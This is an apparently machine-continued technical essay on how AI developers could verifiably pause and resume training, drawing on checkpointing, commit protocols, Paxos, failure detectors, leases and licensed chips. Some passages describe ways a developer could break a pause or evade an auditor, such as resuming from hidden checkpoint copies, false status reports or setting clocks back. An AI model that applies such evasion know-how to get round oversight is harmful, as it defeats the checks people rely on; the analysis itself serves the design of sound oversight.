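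A save interval far from the best one can still waste little time. On the 504-GPU cluster described in *From Detection to Recovery*, a save took about 18 seconds and runs failed every 56 hours, so the best interval was 45 minutes. The operators saved every 133 minutes for most of the run. By the formula, they lost 2.2% of the time instead of 1.3%. Each failure destroyed an average of 59 minutes of work. Loading the data and the saved state at the start of a session took a median of 31 minutes more, and changing the interval would not shorten that.

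Young's formula assumes that failures occur at random and that *M* is much longer than *C* and *T*. At 100,000 GPUs, with several failures an hour, the second assumption is doubtful, and restart time matters far more than the saving interval.

### How often large runs fail

Meta's Llama 3 run, which the company described in 2024, is still a common reference point. It used 16,384 GPUs for 54 days and had 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours. Hardware caused 78% of them, and automated recovery kept the run doing useful training more than 90% of the time, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026).

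Later runs lost less time. Salpekar and colleagues report that a recurring job at Meta on about 32,000 GPUs spent 95 to 97% of its time training, with 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers. ByteDance reached 97% over three months on 9,600 GPUs, and its system can save the training state at every step with less than 0.9% overhead.

Some faults corrupt the numbers without stopping anything. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions to numerical errors on just seven machines, and some of these investigations took days. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of 2 trillion suddenly jumped by more than ten million. Any checkpoint made after such an error preserves it, so a run needs older checkpoints to go back to.

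Developers also often stop runs on purpose. Over three months, ByteDance's platform recorded 9,582 manual restarts for changes to code or data, 17% of all incidents across some 778,000 jobs. In one job on 1,000 GPUs, faults and deliberate changes split ten days of training into 28 separate runs. Engineers therefore already do everything that pausing a single run requires.

### Runs that depend on one another

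DeepSeek used more than ten specialist models as teachers to combine their skills in one student model. The student wrote answers, and the teachers supplied the probabilities they would have given to each possible next token. DeepSeek also trained the student to grade answers itself. Training runs linked like this exchange data, grades, weights and code much as processes exchange messages. The snapshot rule applies to them only by analogy, but the analogy is close as long as one company owns all the runs.

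Suppose model A writes training data for run B. B has learned from A's 40th batch, but A's last saved state dates from its 38th. After a restart, A would write batches 39 and 40 again, and they would differ from the ones B used. If A's weights are fixed, this hardly matters, and B only has to keep the batches it has not yet used. But if A is also learning from B's results, B has learned from a version of A that no longer exists, so the two have to save their states at matching points.

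An answer waiting for C's grade is a message in transit. The company has to save it and record which version of B wrote it and which version of C was grading. If someone improves C during the pause, the new version will grade the rest of the batch by a different standard. To avoid this, the company can restore the old version of C or discard the whole batch. Discarding only the ungraded answers could favour short ones again, if long answers take longer to reach C.

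Changing the software between saving and restarting adds a separate risk. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a successful restart with the old program does not show that a changed program can read the saved state, and recommends recording both versions. If a run fails just after a restart with new code, engineers also have trouble telling whether the code or a machine caused the failure.

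Recording these links is enough for a correct restart, but not for a pause meant to halt progress. If A keeps writing data while B is stopped, B will have more data when it resumes. If D keeps improving B's software, B will also run faster than it did before the pause.

| Link | What to record for a correct restart | What to cut for a real pause |
|---|---|---|
| A writes data for B | Unused batches and A's version | New data for B |
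| C grades B's answers | Ungraded answers and the versions of B and C | Grading, and improvements to C |
| D writes B's software | The software version when B stopped | Work on B's software |
| B's saved checkpoints feed later training | Which saved checkpoint each later stage used | The later stages |

In *ByteCheckpoint*, Wan and colleagues counted how often ByteDance's engineers had to rearrange a saved checkpoint for a different set of GPUs. Over six months, they did this 1,870 times to resume pretraining, 13,080 times to begin another stage and 19,844 times to evaluate a model. Most of this activity would continue if a company stopped only pretraining.

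Elnozahy and colleagues describe a way to find which processes have to save together. The process that starts the save contacts every process it has exchanged messages with since the last save. Those processes do the same, and so on until the search reaches no new processes. The same search would find the runs that a joint pause has to include. At Anthropic, where Claude writes most of the code, it would probably lead from any one run to nearly every project in the company. The search is much less reliable between companies, because each company would have to disclose its links truthfully and might regard them as trade secrets.

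### Actions that no saved state can undo

Elnozahy and colleagues point out that rolling back a computer does not undo its effects on the outside world. A cash machine, for example, cannot take back the money it has paid out. They propose that before a system sends any output, it should make sure it can recover the state that produced that output. After a failure, the computer can then at least recover a record of the payment.

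Agents send emails, make payments and change records on other companies' servers. Zhou and colleagues deliberately limit their method to agents whose isolated environment blocks changes to anything outside it. Agents working for customers usually have no such limit. If an operator restores one to a state from before a payment, it may pay again. The second request will probably be worded slightly differently, so the receiving system may treat it as new. *Always-On Agents* (2026) adds that a restored agent can regain a permission that someone had since revoked. Only 27 of the 435 works it surveys offer any way to roll an agent back.

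DeepSeek logs every command an agent runs and its result. When an interrupted job resumes, the system returns the logged results instead of running the commands again. This can prevent a duplicate payment, for example, but even a perfect log cannot reverse the first one. The log also has no result for a command that was still running when the job stopped. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* distinguishes a request that definitely did not run, which is safe to repeat, from one whose outcome is unknown, which is not. If a payment was interrupted, someone has to ask the bank whether it went through. It is therefore better to pause agents between actions than during one, and to list any request that is still open.

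### Why a pause is cheap to reverse

A planned stop loses almost no work, because the run can save just beforehand. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system that tries to save before stopping whenever online services need its chips back. The run can later continue on a different number of GPUs or in a different building. On the 504-GPU cluster, a saved checkpoint was about 1.3 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could copy in under 20 minutes.

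Saving a consistent state makes it easier to agree to a pause. A developer can stop on weak evidence, since a false alarm would delay the run by some weeks and leave chips idle but would not erase the months of training already done. If a review finds that something went wrong late in the run, the developer can go back to an earlier checkpoint instead of starting over.

Saving a checkpoint also makes a pause easier to break. The developer keeps everything it needs to resume, and it could restart from a copy at one site while inspectors watch idle machines at another. Deleting the checkpoint in front of witnesses would not rule this out, because they could not know how many copies exist. A saved checkpoint is also a working model. A developer that halts pretraining after four-fifths of the data could complete the later training stages and start using the model, and an agreement that bans only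 further pretraining would allow this.

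## How participants agree to stop or to continue

Participants lose little by stopping a training run if they save it first, but they still have to agree to stop. Anthropic's position is that it would expect to pause if others verifiably did the same. Two parties that can communicate only by message may never manage to act on such a conditional offer, even if both are honest and want to stop.

The database researcher Jim Gray turned this difficulty into a puzzle in 1978. Two divisions of an army are camped on separate hills above an enemy. They will win if they attack together, but either will lose if it attacks alone. The generals, A and B, have no plan yet, and neither will attack unless he is sure the other will too. They can communicate only by messenger. The crossing takes an hour, and the enemy may capture the messenger on the way.

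A sends B the message "attack at dawn", and it arrives. B now knows the plan, but A doesn't know that B knows, so A won't attack. B therefore sends a confirmation, which also arrives. But B doesn't know whether A received it, and knows that A won't attack without it. So A has to confirm the confirmation, and so on.

Halpern and Moses (1990) prove in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* that no number of messages is enough for the two generals to coordinate an attack, even if every message arrives. Suppose some plan works, and take the smallest number of delivered messages with which it does. That number can't be zero, because B would then never have heard of the attack. Whoever sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the plan guarantees that both generals attack or neither does, the receiver has to attack even if that message is lost.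 The plan therefore works with one message fewer, which contradicts the assumption that the number was the smallest.

### Common knowledge

The generals lack what Halpern and Moses call common knowledge. If E*φ* means that everyone in a group knows the fact *φ*, and E²*φ* means that everyone knows that everyone knows it, then *φ* is common knowledge when

E*φ*, E²*φ*, E³*φ*, ...

are all true, without end. Each message that arrives adds at most one level. Halpern and Moses prove that whenever the generals attack under a correct plan, the attack is common knowledge between them. They also prove that messages over an unreliable channel can't make anything common knowledge that would not have been so without them.

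Making a fact common knowledge can change what people do even if they all knew it already and learn only that the others know it too. Suppose Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see only the other's. Their father repeatedly asks whether either can prove that their own forehead is muddy, and both keep answering no. If he first announces that at least one of them is muddy, both answer no the first time and yes the second. Alice reasons that if her own forehead were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and answered yes at once, and Bob reasons the same way about his. Both children already knew what their father announced, but now each knows that the other knows it. Telling them separately would have changed nothing. Developers who each privately have the same worry about a model may be in a similar position, and a joint statement could then change what they are willing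 to do even if it tells them nothing new about the model.

Participants can fail to reach common knowledge even if every message arrives. Suppose a message takes either no time or exactly one day, and nobody can tell which. The sender has to wait a day to be sure that it arrived. The receiver can't be sure that this day has passed until a day after receiving the message, and each further level of knowing what the other knows takes another day. A shared clock solves this if the message states when it was sent and everyone knows that messages arrive within a day. The message's contents then become common knowledge one day after the stated time.

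Participants can also settle for a weaker goal than acting simultaneously. If all messages arrive within a known window, they can guarantee to act within that window of one another, though not at the same instant. If messages may be lost, they can't guarantee that if one attacks, the other eventually will, but they can make it very likely. If each messenger has a 90% chance of getting through, A could send three and attack regardless, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of attacking alone.

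Coordinating is easier for companies than for the generals in the two generals problem, because companies share a calendar and can sign a dated agreement in the same room. A developer with a saved checkpoint also loses little by stopping alone for a few days, so it can stop first without being certain that the others will follow. The larger difficulty for companies, which the puzzle leaves out, is knowing whether the messages they receive are true.

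### Two-phase commit

Databases face a version of the problem in which the participants need not act at the same moment. A bank transfer may take money from an account on one machine and add it to an account on another, and either both changes must happen or neither. Gray and Lamport (2004), in *Consensus on Transaction Commit*, state the safety properties: no participant may carry out the change while another cancels it, none may reverse a decision once made, and none may carry out the change until all have declared themselves prepared.

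The classic method, two-phase commit, uses one coordinator.

1. The coordinator sends every participant a request to prepare.
2. Each participant votes. One that votes yes first stores everything it needs to carry out the change, even after a crash.
3. The coordinator decides and records the decision in permanent storage. It may approve the change only if every vote is yes. If a vote is no or fails to arrive in time, it cancels.
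4. The coordinator announces the decision, and the participants act on it.

A participant can cancel on its own until it votes. If it votes yes, it gives up that right and has to keep the affected data locked until it learns the outcome. With five participants, the exchange takes 14 messages, or 12 if the coordinator runs on the same machine as the participant that starts it.

The five developers and their auditor could use the same procedure, with the auditor as coordinator. Suppose each pass covers a particular training plan, and the five want to start on the same terms or not at all. On 1 March the auditor asks A to E whether they are ready. A developer that votes yes confirms that it has passed its review and promises not to start or change its plan until it hears the outcome. If any developer votes no, the auditor cancels the round and all five stay paused. By 10 March all five have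 voted yes, so the auditor should write "start" in its register and notify them.

Instead, the auditor shuts down that afternoon, and nobody can read the register. B has voted yes but hasn't heard the result. It can't start, because another developer may have voted no, or the auditor may have cancelled the round over a late vote. It can't withdraw either, because the auditor may have written "start" and told A just before shutting down, and A may already be training on the understanding that B's plan is fixed.

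B can ask the others, which sometimes settles the matter. If A received the notice to start, B can start too. If D voted no, the auditor can't have approved the round, so B can safely cancel. But if C, D and E all voted yes and heard nothing, and A doesn't reply, all four are stuck. Even if A replies that it also voted yes and heard nothing, the five can't safely start, because the register may contain a cancellation that the auditor would announce after reopening.

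The five companies could meet, declare the old register void and appoint another auditor. Programs could do this only if someone had written that remedy into them. Company A would have to be at the meeting, because it is the one that may have started.

If a round gets stuck, the four developers at least stay paused. But if the five were voting on whether to stop runs already under way, developers that had voted yes might keep training for months while they waited for the announcement. An agreement could prevent this by requiring each developer to save its run and stop as soon as it votes yes, and to resume only if the auditor cancels.

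### Three-phase commit

*Nonblocking Commit Protocols* (Skeen, 1981) traces this kind of blocking to a participant that has voted yes but not heard the result. That participant can't rule out that another has already carried out the change, or that another has cancelled it. The paper proves that a protocol avoids such blocking only if no participant is ever in a state where others could have done either, and no participant carries out the change while another is still unsure that all the votes were yes.

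Three-phase commit satisfies both conditions by adding a notice. After collecting five yes votes, the auditor announces "all have voted yes, prepare to start". It sends "start" only after all five developers have acknowledged the notice. A developer that hasn't received the notice therefore knows that nobody has started, and one that has received it knows that everyone voted yes.

If the auditor fails, the remaining participants choose a backup coordinator, which decides based on its own state. For example, the first notice may have reached only B and C. If D becomes the backup, it cancels the round for everyone, which is safe because nobody has started. If B becomes the backup, it sends the notice to the others and then tells them to start. In both cases, the backup brings everyone to its own state before announcing a decision, so that its successor will reach the same result if it fails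 too.

This works if the network never fails and reliably reports which participants have crashed. Suppose that A, B and C have received the notice, D and E have not, and the connection between the two groups breaks. Each group treats the other as crashed, so A, B and C start while D and E cancel, which is what the protocol was meant to prevent. In an interview with Dr. Dobb's, Gray described the same failure with two computers and a broken phone line. Each computer acts as if the other is down and it is in charge, so both keep paying out money and their records diverge.

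Gray and Lamport criticise earlier attempts to repair two-phase commit on similar grounds. Most attempts appointed a new coordinator, but Gray and Lamport found no complete version with a proof that it worked. One standard textbook, for instance, doesn't explain what a participant should do when two processes both claim to be the coordinator. Between companies, Skeen's second assumption is less likely to hold than his first, because a participant's silence doesn't prove that it has crashed.

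### Deciding by majority

A majority rule lets at most one side of a split network act. Suppose five recorders keep the register instead of one, and a decision counts only when at least three have recorded it. With only five recorders, any two groups of three share at least one member, so at most one side has three after a split. In general, 2*F* + 1 recorders can keep making decisions after losing any *F* of them, because the remaining *F* + 1 are a majority.

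A single vote may not settle the decision. If two recorders write "start", two write "cancel" and the fifth crashes, nobody can tell whether the fifth completed a majority. The recorders must therefore be able to accept a later proposal without overturning a decision a majority has already made. The best-known method is Paxos, which numbers the proposals. *Paxos Made Simple* (Lamport, 2001) describes it in two phases.

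1. A coordinator chooses a new number *n* and asks the recorders to promise never again to accept a proposal with a lower number. Each one that promises also reports the highest-numbered proposal it has already accepted.
2. If a majority replies, the coordinator sends out a proposal numbered *n*. It has to repeat the value of the highest-numbered proposal in the replies, and may choose freely only if they contain none. A recorder accepts the proposal unless it has since promised a higher number to someone else.

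Suppose coordinator X makes proposal 1, "start". Recorders 1, 2 and 3 accept it, which makes it final, but X crashes before telling anyone. Coordinator Y takes over with proposal 2 and would otherwise propose "cancel". Recorders 1 and 2 don't answer, so Y relies on recorders 3, 4 and 5. Recorder 3 reports that it accepted "start", so the rule requires Y to propose "start" too. This preserves the decision even though Y doesn't know it was final.

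Now suppose X's proposal had reached only recorders 1 and 2. Recorders 3, 4 and 5 have nothing to report, so Y may propose "cancel". If X's message reaches recorder 3 later, recorder 3 refuses it because it has promised to accept nothing numbered below 2, so "start" can never get a third acceptance.

Paxos never produces two different decisions, however many coordinators compete, but it may produce none for a while. Coordinator X can obtain promises for number 1, then coordinator Y for number 2 before X's proposal arrives, then X for number 3 before Y's arrives, and so on. Progress is guaranteed only if one coordinator works undisturbed for long enough. *In Search of an Understandable Consensus Algorithm*, by Ongaro and Ousterhout, presents Raft, which produces an equivalent result and was designed to be easier to understand. Raft separates choosing a coordinator, which it calls a leader,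 from copying the record. Students in a user study found it easier to learn than Paxos.

*Flexible Paxos* (2016) points out that every group that makes promises must overlap with every group that accepts proposals, but two groups that accept proposals need not overlap with each other. With four recorders, a coordinator could collect promises from three and acceptances from only two, because any group of three shares at least one recorder with any group of two.

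### Removing the single coordinator

Gray and Lamport's Paxos Commit combines majority recording with two-phase commit. Each participant sends its vote to a shared set of recorders, which run Paxos separately for each vote. The change goes ahead only if the recorders settle on yes for every participant. If a participant doesn't respond, a coordinator can try to have a no recorded in its place, but it must keep any yes that a majority may already have accepted.

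Three audit offices could replace the single auditor as recorders for the five developers. If one office closes after the votes are in, the other two are still a majority and have all the votes between them. Any developer can learn the result from them, and a new coordinator can finish an incomplete round. If two offices close, the round is stuck again. The extra reliability takes only five more messages than two-phase commit, 17 instead of 12. A faster version that saves a step uses 20. With only one recorder, the method is the same as ordinary two-phase commit.

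In this arrangement, every developer has to vote yes, and a majority of the recorders is needed only to establish that a vote is safely on record.

Participants also have to agree on who votes. If developer F joins during a round, some participants might count five votes and others six. Gray and Lamport close the list of voters before a decision and run Paxos once more to agree on who is on it. A pact would likewise have to fix its membership for each round and specify when newcomers' votes start to count.

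Large databases already combine two-phase commit with Paxos. *Consus* (2016) explains that Google's Spanner runs two-phase commit between participants, each of which is a group of machines running a form of Paxos, so a participant can survive the loss of one machine. An equivalent for companies would be harder to build, because several offices of one auditor may depend on the same budget, answer to the same court or make the same mistake, and so fail together. Paxos also assumes that recorders may crash but never report false information.

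### The Fischer, Lynch and Paterson theorem

Deciding by majority removes the dependence on any one recorder, but it can't guarantee that participants ever reach a decision. In *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985), Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved that no deterministic protocol can guarantee agreement on one of two values in a completely asynchronous system where one process may crash without warning.

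"Completely asynchronous" means that messages and processes may be arbitrarily slow, that there are no synchronised clocks, and that no process can tell whether another has crashed or is just slow. "Deterministic" means that the protocol makes no random choices. The theorem otherwise assumes favourable conditions, in which every message to a working process eventually arrives, exactly once and uncorrupted, and no process sends false information. The protocol also has to meet only three weak requirements: no two processes may decide differently, each value must be a possible outcome for some set of starting votes, and some process must eventually decide.

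The proof shows that an undecided system, one that could still end with either value, can stay undecided forever.

At least one set of starting votes must leave the result undecided. Suppose instead that every set fixed the result, some at 0 and others at 1. We can turn a set that leads to 0 into one that leads to 1 by changing one vote at a time, so at some step a change in a single process's vote, say P's, switches the result. But P may crash before it sends anything. The other processes would then go through the same events in both cases and reach the same decision, which is a contradiction.

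An undecided system can always deliver its next waiting message and remain undecided, though it may have to deliver certain other messages first. If this were false, there would be a moment when delivering the message to its recipient, P, right away would fix the result as 0, but delivering it after one other step would fix the result as 1. If a different process takes that other step, the order can't affect the result, because neither process receives anything from the other in between. If P takes both steps, P could stop responding before either one, and the other processes would have to decide without it because it may have crashed. But P may only be slow, and it could later take the two steps in either order, one of which makes the result 0 and the other 1. The decision the other processes had already made would conflict with one of those results.

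The system can therefore keep delivering waiting messages to every process in turn without ever reaching a decision. No process crashes in this endless run. The possibility of a crash is enough to allow it, because the other processes must be ready to continue without P. The first section's argument about A and B was simpler, since A needed a report that only B could give. Here the processes can settle on either value but still can't be sure of finishing.

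Fischer and colleagues conclude that every asynchronous commit protocol has a "window of vulnerability", a period in which one slow or missing process can hold up all the others. In the example, that window opened on 10 March. Adding a fourth or fifth phase would change when the window occurs but would not eliminate it.

The theorem doesn't show that endless delay is likely, and it doesn't rule out protocols in which processes never reach conflicting decisions. It also doesn't apply when processes fail only before the protocol starts. For that case, Fischer and colleagues give a protocol that always finishes if a majority of processes are alive at the start.

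Engineers usually get around the theorem by assuming partial synchrony, which means that delays may be unlimited for a while but eventually stay within some bound. Paxos suits this assumption because it is safe however long the delays are, and it finishes once delays stay within the bound for long enough and one coordinator is in charge. The other standard method is randomisation. In a simple scheme, processes that fail to agree toss coins to choose their next votes. Five coins all match once in 16 rounds on average, so the probability that the processes disagree forever is zero, although no particular round is certain to produce agreement.

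The theorem does not strictly apply to companies, because they have calendars and can set deadlines. It is still useful for checking the draft of a pact. If the draft guarantees both that developers will never act on different decisions and that they will always reach a decision, it has to state an assumption about time. Deadlines and leases, which are permissions that lapse unless someone renews them, determine what happens when that assumption fails.

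### Unanimity, majority and veto

Three voting rules are easy to confuse. Under unanimity, work continues only if every participant says yes. Under majority rule, it continues if more than half do. Under a veto rule, it continues unless somebody says no. Unanimity and veto give the same result when everyone answers, but if someone is silent and nobody says no, work stops under unanimity and continues under a veto rule.

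| Votes of five participants | Unanimity to proceed | Majority to proceed | Any single veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five yes | Continue | Continue | Continue |
| Four yes, one no | Stop | Continue | Stop |
| Four yes, one silent | Stop | Continue | Continue |
| Two yes, three silent | Stop | Stop | Continue |

None of the computing papers discusses AI developers, so a rule for them has to be chosen by analogy. A joint review point is most like a database commit, which requires every participant to be ready, so proceeding should require unanimity. Under majority rule, three developers that had passed could start while E's model was still failing its review. Under a veto rule, E's run could begin if E's reviewer had not replied. Majority rule is right for the offices that record the outcome, because they all hold copies of the same facts and agreement among most of them is enough.

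The comparison does not hold for motive, because a company might vote no to hold back a competitor. The pact can limit this by having the auditor, instead of the developer, vote on each developer's readiness and requiring the auditor to cite evidence. A developer could still delay by submitting its model late.

Several auditors who examine the same model are all answering one question, unlike five developers with a model each. A majority vote among the auditors may therefore be reasonable, depending on how often each auditor is wrong and which mistake would do more harm.

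## What happens when a participant is slow, absent or crashes

Unanimity, majority and veto each need a rule for a participant that hasn't answered. If delays have no upper limit, the others can't tell from its silence whether it has crashed or is only slow, as with A and B in the first section. In *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*, Chandra and Toueg trace the Fischer, Lynch and Paterson theorem to this difficulty. They get around it by letting participants guess who has crashed, and they work out how good the guesses have to be.

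### Failure detectors

A failure detector is the part of a program that estimates which other participants have crashed. Each participant runs its own detector, which keeps a list of suspected participants. The detector may add a working participant by mistake and remove it later, and two participants may have different lists at the same time.

Chandra and Toueg define failure detectors by two properties. Completeness requires a detector to eventually suspect every participant that has crashed. Accuracy limits its mistakes about participants that are still working. Each property is easy to satisfy alone, since a detector that suspects everyone is complete and one that suspects no one is accurate.

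The weakest failure detector considered has to meet only two conditions. For each crashed participant, at least one working participant must eventually suspect it permanently. There must also be at least one working participant that all the others eventually stop suspecting. The detector may wrongly suspect other working participants forever. These conditions are enough to reach agreement if a majority of participants keep working, because the participant everyone trusts can act as coordinator for long enough to finish a round. If the detector doesn't meet them, participants may never decide, but they still never make conflicting decisions.

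A wrong guess therefore harms liveness but not safety, as long as nobody acts on the guess alone. The rule in the first section lacks this protection, because it has A start after *T* days of silence from B.

Most failure detectors rely on heartbeats, short messages that each participant sends at regular intervals to show that it is still working. If one participant hears nothing from another within a set time, called the timeout, it suspects that the other has crashed. If a message arrives later, it withdraws the suspicion and gives that sender a longer timeout in future. This works for machines, but a pact between developers that copied it would reward lateness with longer deadlines.

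### The price of a timeout

A shorter timeout lets participants notice a crash sooner, but it also makes them more likely to suspect others that are only slow. *On the Quality of Service of Failure Detectors* (Chen, Toueg and Aguilera, 2000) measures how quickly a detector notices a crash, how often it makes a mistake and how long each mistake lasts. The share of time for which a detector is right doesn't show how often it makes mistakes. A detector that alternately trusts a working participant for 12 seconds and suspects it for 4 is right 75% of the time, and so is one that alternates between 3 seconds and 1. But the second makes four times as many mistakes, which matters if each mistake interrupts something expensive.

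They also found a flaw in the usual method, which starts the timer when a heartbeat arrives. If one heartbeat is unusually fast, the timer for the next starts early, and a normal delay can look like a crash. If the last heartbeat before a crash is unusually slow, the crash goes unnoticed for longer. They recommend fixed deadlines, which the detector counts from the time each heartbeat was due to leave. If heartbeats leave every *η* days and the detector allows *δ* days for delivery, it notices any crash within

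*η* + *δ*

days, however slow the last heartbeat was. No other detector with the same limit and the same number of heartbeats is right more of the time.

Suppose the five developers each send the auditor a status report every Monday, and the delays follow an exponential distribution with a mean of one day. If the auditor waits three days for a late report before suspecting that a developer has disappeared, it notices a disappearance within 10 days, but 5% of reports miss the deadline. With 260 reports a year, it wrongly suspects a developer about 13 times a year. If it waits seven days, it notices a disappearance within 14 days and wrongly suspects a developer about once every four years. The four extra days are well worth it here, but they would help less with a developer that delays on purpose, because it would use up whatever time the auditor allowed.

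False suspicions of failure can also cause more false suspicions. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes an October 2025 outage at Amazon's cloud computing business. A checking system there tests whether machines are healthy and takes failed ones out of service. During the outage, it tested new machines before their network settings had arrived, so healthy machines alternately failed and passed the checks and were repeatedly removed and returned to service. These changes overloaded the checking system, which then removed even more capacity. Engineers had to turn off the automatic removals, and AWS is adding a limit on how much capacity the checking system can remove.

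### Six cases for the five developers

The pact needs a default rule for when the auditor suspects that something is wrong. The table applies the two possible defaults to the agreement from the first section, under which none of developers A to E may start a new training run until all five have passed a review. F is a sixth developer outside the pact.

| Case | Fail-closed | Fail-open |
|---|---|---|
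| E's review is late | A to D wait, however long it takes | A to D start on the deadline, before E has passed |
| E is silent | A to D wait for a company that may no longer exist | A to D start, and E may be training too |
| E crashed and returns with an old permission | E stays stopped until the auditor issues a new one | E trains under terms that the others have since replaced |
| F never joined | A to E stay stopped until F agrees to stop too, while F trains | A to E follow their own schedule and ignore F |
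| D reports falsely | D's report looks normal, so the default never applies | The same |
| The auditor is unreachable | All five stay stopped, including any that have passed | All five may start without a review |

Neither default helps against a false report, because both apply only when information is missing. For example, AWS had designed its customer support site to skip an account database if the database failed to respond, which is a fail-open rule. During the same outage, the database responded with invalid data, so the site locked out legitimate users for almost three hours.

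The two defaults also give people different reasons to stop the auditor from responding. Under a fail-closed rule, anyone who can cut off the auditor can stop all five developers. Under a fail-open rule, a developer that expects to fail its review benefits if the auditor stops responding. A fail-open pact must therefore prevent the developers from controlling the auditor's access or paying its bills.

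A short fail-closed stop does little harm if the developers have saved their runs, so it is the better default for the first days or weeks of a silence. After that, the pact could keep E's permission suspended until E answers, but make A to D wait only until a fixed date. If the pact aims to keep unreviewed models from being trained, A to D can then go ahead safely, because E still can't start. But if it aims to stop anyone from gaining a lead, the fixed date defeats that aim by letting A to D move ahead of E.

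### Removing a member

Suppose E has been silent for three weeks and the others want to continue without it. They need a majority of the old membership to remove it, for the same reason that the recorders needed a majority to decide. If A, B and C lost contact with D and E, only the group of three could remove the other group, because removal would take three votes.

A removed member may still be working. Isis, an early system for building fault-tolerant programs, dealt with this by making any wrongly suspected participant crash, so that the suspicion became true. A pact could similarly require a removed developer to stop training, but a developer that has just lost its membership has little reason to obey.

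The returning member may also still hold a permission from before its removal. Kleppmann (2016) describes how this goes wrong in software. Program 1 gets the exclusive right to change a file for a limited time and then freezes, perhaps while it clears unused memory. Its right expires, and program 2 gets the right and changes the file. Program 1 then resumes as if no time had passed and overwrites program 2's work. Checking the time just before writing doesn't prevent this, because program 1 could freeze between the check and the write. The network could also delay the write. GitHub, the software hosting company, once had data arrive about 90 seconds late.

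Kleppmann solves this by numbering the permissions. Program 1 holds number 33 and program 2 holds number 34. Once the storage system has accepted a change with number 34, it rejects any with number 33. This works even if program 1 has not detected that its permission has expired, but only if the storage system checks every change.

The AWS outage began because a program made this check too early. Several copies of the program updated the internet address records of a database service. One copy confirmed that its plan was newer than the current one, but was then delayed for a long time. Meanwhile, another copy installed a much newer plan, which the first copy later overwrote with its older one. A clean-up process then deleted the older plan, leaving the service with no address.

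In a pact, the auditor could number its permissions and issue a higher number whenever the terms or the membership change. If E came back under a new owner with permission 33 after the auditor had issued 34, someone other than E would have to reject the old permission. A cloud company that rents processors to E could check the number each time E started or restarted a run. If E owns its data centre, no outside party is there to check the number, so the chips would have to do it.

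### How many failures a group can survive

As with the recorders, a group needs at least 2*f* + 1 participants to survive *f* crashes, so that any two sets large enough to decide share a member. It needs more participants if some of them may lie. A group of *n* can't wait for more than *n* − *f* answers, because the other *f* may never come, and any two sets of *n* − *f* participants share at least *n* − 2*f* members.

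If *f* participants may have Byzantine faults, all the shared members might be liars that vote one way in one group and the other way in the other. At least one shared member has to be honest, so *n* − 2*f* must be at least *f* + 1, which gives

*n* ≥ 3*f* + 1

Five participants can therefore survive two crashes but only one liar. Two liars require a group of seven.

Even if messages always arrive on time, three participants can't be sure of agreeing when one of them lies, unless they sign their messages. Suppose the coordinator tells A to start, and B tells A that the coordinator said to cancel. A can't tell whether the coordinator gave two different orders or B is lying, because A receives the same messages in both cases. With signatures, B can't invent an order from the coordinator, so three participants are enough as long as delays have a known limit. Without such a limit, the group needs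 four even with signatures, because the argument about shared members still applies.

The bounds apply to questions that every participant can vote on, such as whether the auditor recorded a pass. They don't help if D lies about its own training run, because the other four have no independent information to outvote it with.

### Deadlock

Work can also stop when nobody has failed. Suppose A's overseer won't approve A's model until it can compare A's results with B's, and B's overseer is waiting for A's results for the same reason. Both overseers are at work and send their weekly reports on time, so a failure detector won't flag either of them. But the two reviews are deadlocked and will never finish.

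A program can detect a deadlock if participants declare what they are waiting for. In *SyncPlan* (You, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a language model plans the moves of several video game characters, and the plan can make one character wait until another reaches a certain point. At every frame, the system checks whether any characters are waiting for each other in a loop. If they are, none of them can move, and the system prompts the language model for a new plan. The full system completed 86.3% of its tasks in Honor of Kings, a five-on-five battle game. The loop check would miss a character waiting for a game event that never happens, so such a system also needs time limits.

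The auditor could keep the same kind of diagram for the five developers. It could also prevent loops by numbering the reviews and letting each one wait only for reviews with lower numbers. A loop would require at least one review to wait for a higher-numbered one, which the rule forbids. If A's review is number 1 and B's is number 2, B's overseer may wait for A's results, but A's overseer has to decide without B's results.

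### Leases

In *Leases*, Cary Gray and Cheriton (1989) proposed that file servers use leases, which lapse unless renewed. (Jim Gray, of the two generals, is a different person.) A computer that keeps its own copy of a file holds a lease on it for, say, ten seconds. During that time, the server allows no changes to the file without the holder's consent. If the holder doesn't answer, the server waits for the lease to run out and then allows the change. The server never has to find out whether the holder has crashed or is only slow, because it waits no more than ten seconds either way.

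Short leases reduce the wait after a crash but require more renewals. Using data from a real system, Gray and Cheriton calculated that ten-second leases would need a tenth of the messages required to check the file at every use. The server's total traffic would be 4.5% higher than with leases that never expire.

In the pact, the auditor could give each developer a seven-day lease to train and renew it every day. To stop all five, it would stop renewing the leases. The stop would take effect within about seven days, even for a developer the auditor couldn't reach. But if the auditor were out of action for longer than that, everyone would have to stop, whether or not there was any danger. Daily renewal matters because a developer that waited until the last day could lose its lease in an outage of a few hours. A 30-day lease would survive a much longer outage, but training could continue for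 up to 30 days after a decision to stop.

Recovering from an outage can be difficult too. An AWS management system holds a lease on each physical server and renews it every few minutes. In the October outage, these leases gradually lapsed. Customers' programs that were already running continued, but AWS couldn't start new ones on servers without a lease. When the database recovered, the management system tried to restore all the leases together, which took so long that its attempts timed out. Engineers had to limit the incoming work and restart parts of the system, and about three hours passed before every server had a lease again. An auditor could easily renew five leases in a day, but an issuer responsible for millions of chips might have the same problem AWS did.

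Leases also depend on clocks. If the holder's clock runs slow or the issuer's runs fast, the holder may continue after the lease has ended by the issuer's clock. The opposite errors only cause early renewals. Gray and Cheriton therefore shorten the holder's term by the message's delivery time plus an allowance for clock error. Over seven days, a clock that loses 1% would give a developer an extra 1.7 hours, which hardly matters.

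Sudden clock jumps are more dangerous than drift. Kleppmann gives an example with five machines that grant a lease by majority. Client 1 gets its lease from machines A, B and C. C's clock then jumps forward, so C treats the lease as expired and joins D and E in granting a lease to client 2. Both clients now hold leases granted by a majority. A developer might also set its clock back on purpose, so a pact should state the end of each lease as a calendar date and use the auditor's clock to determine when the lease has ended.

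### Chips that need renewed licences

A lease stops only a developer that respects it. Several researchers have therefore proposed AI chips that stop working without a renewed licence. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a design with thousands of small security blocks on each chip.

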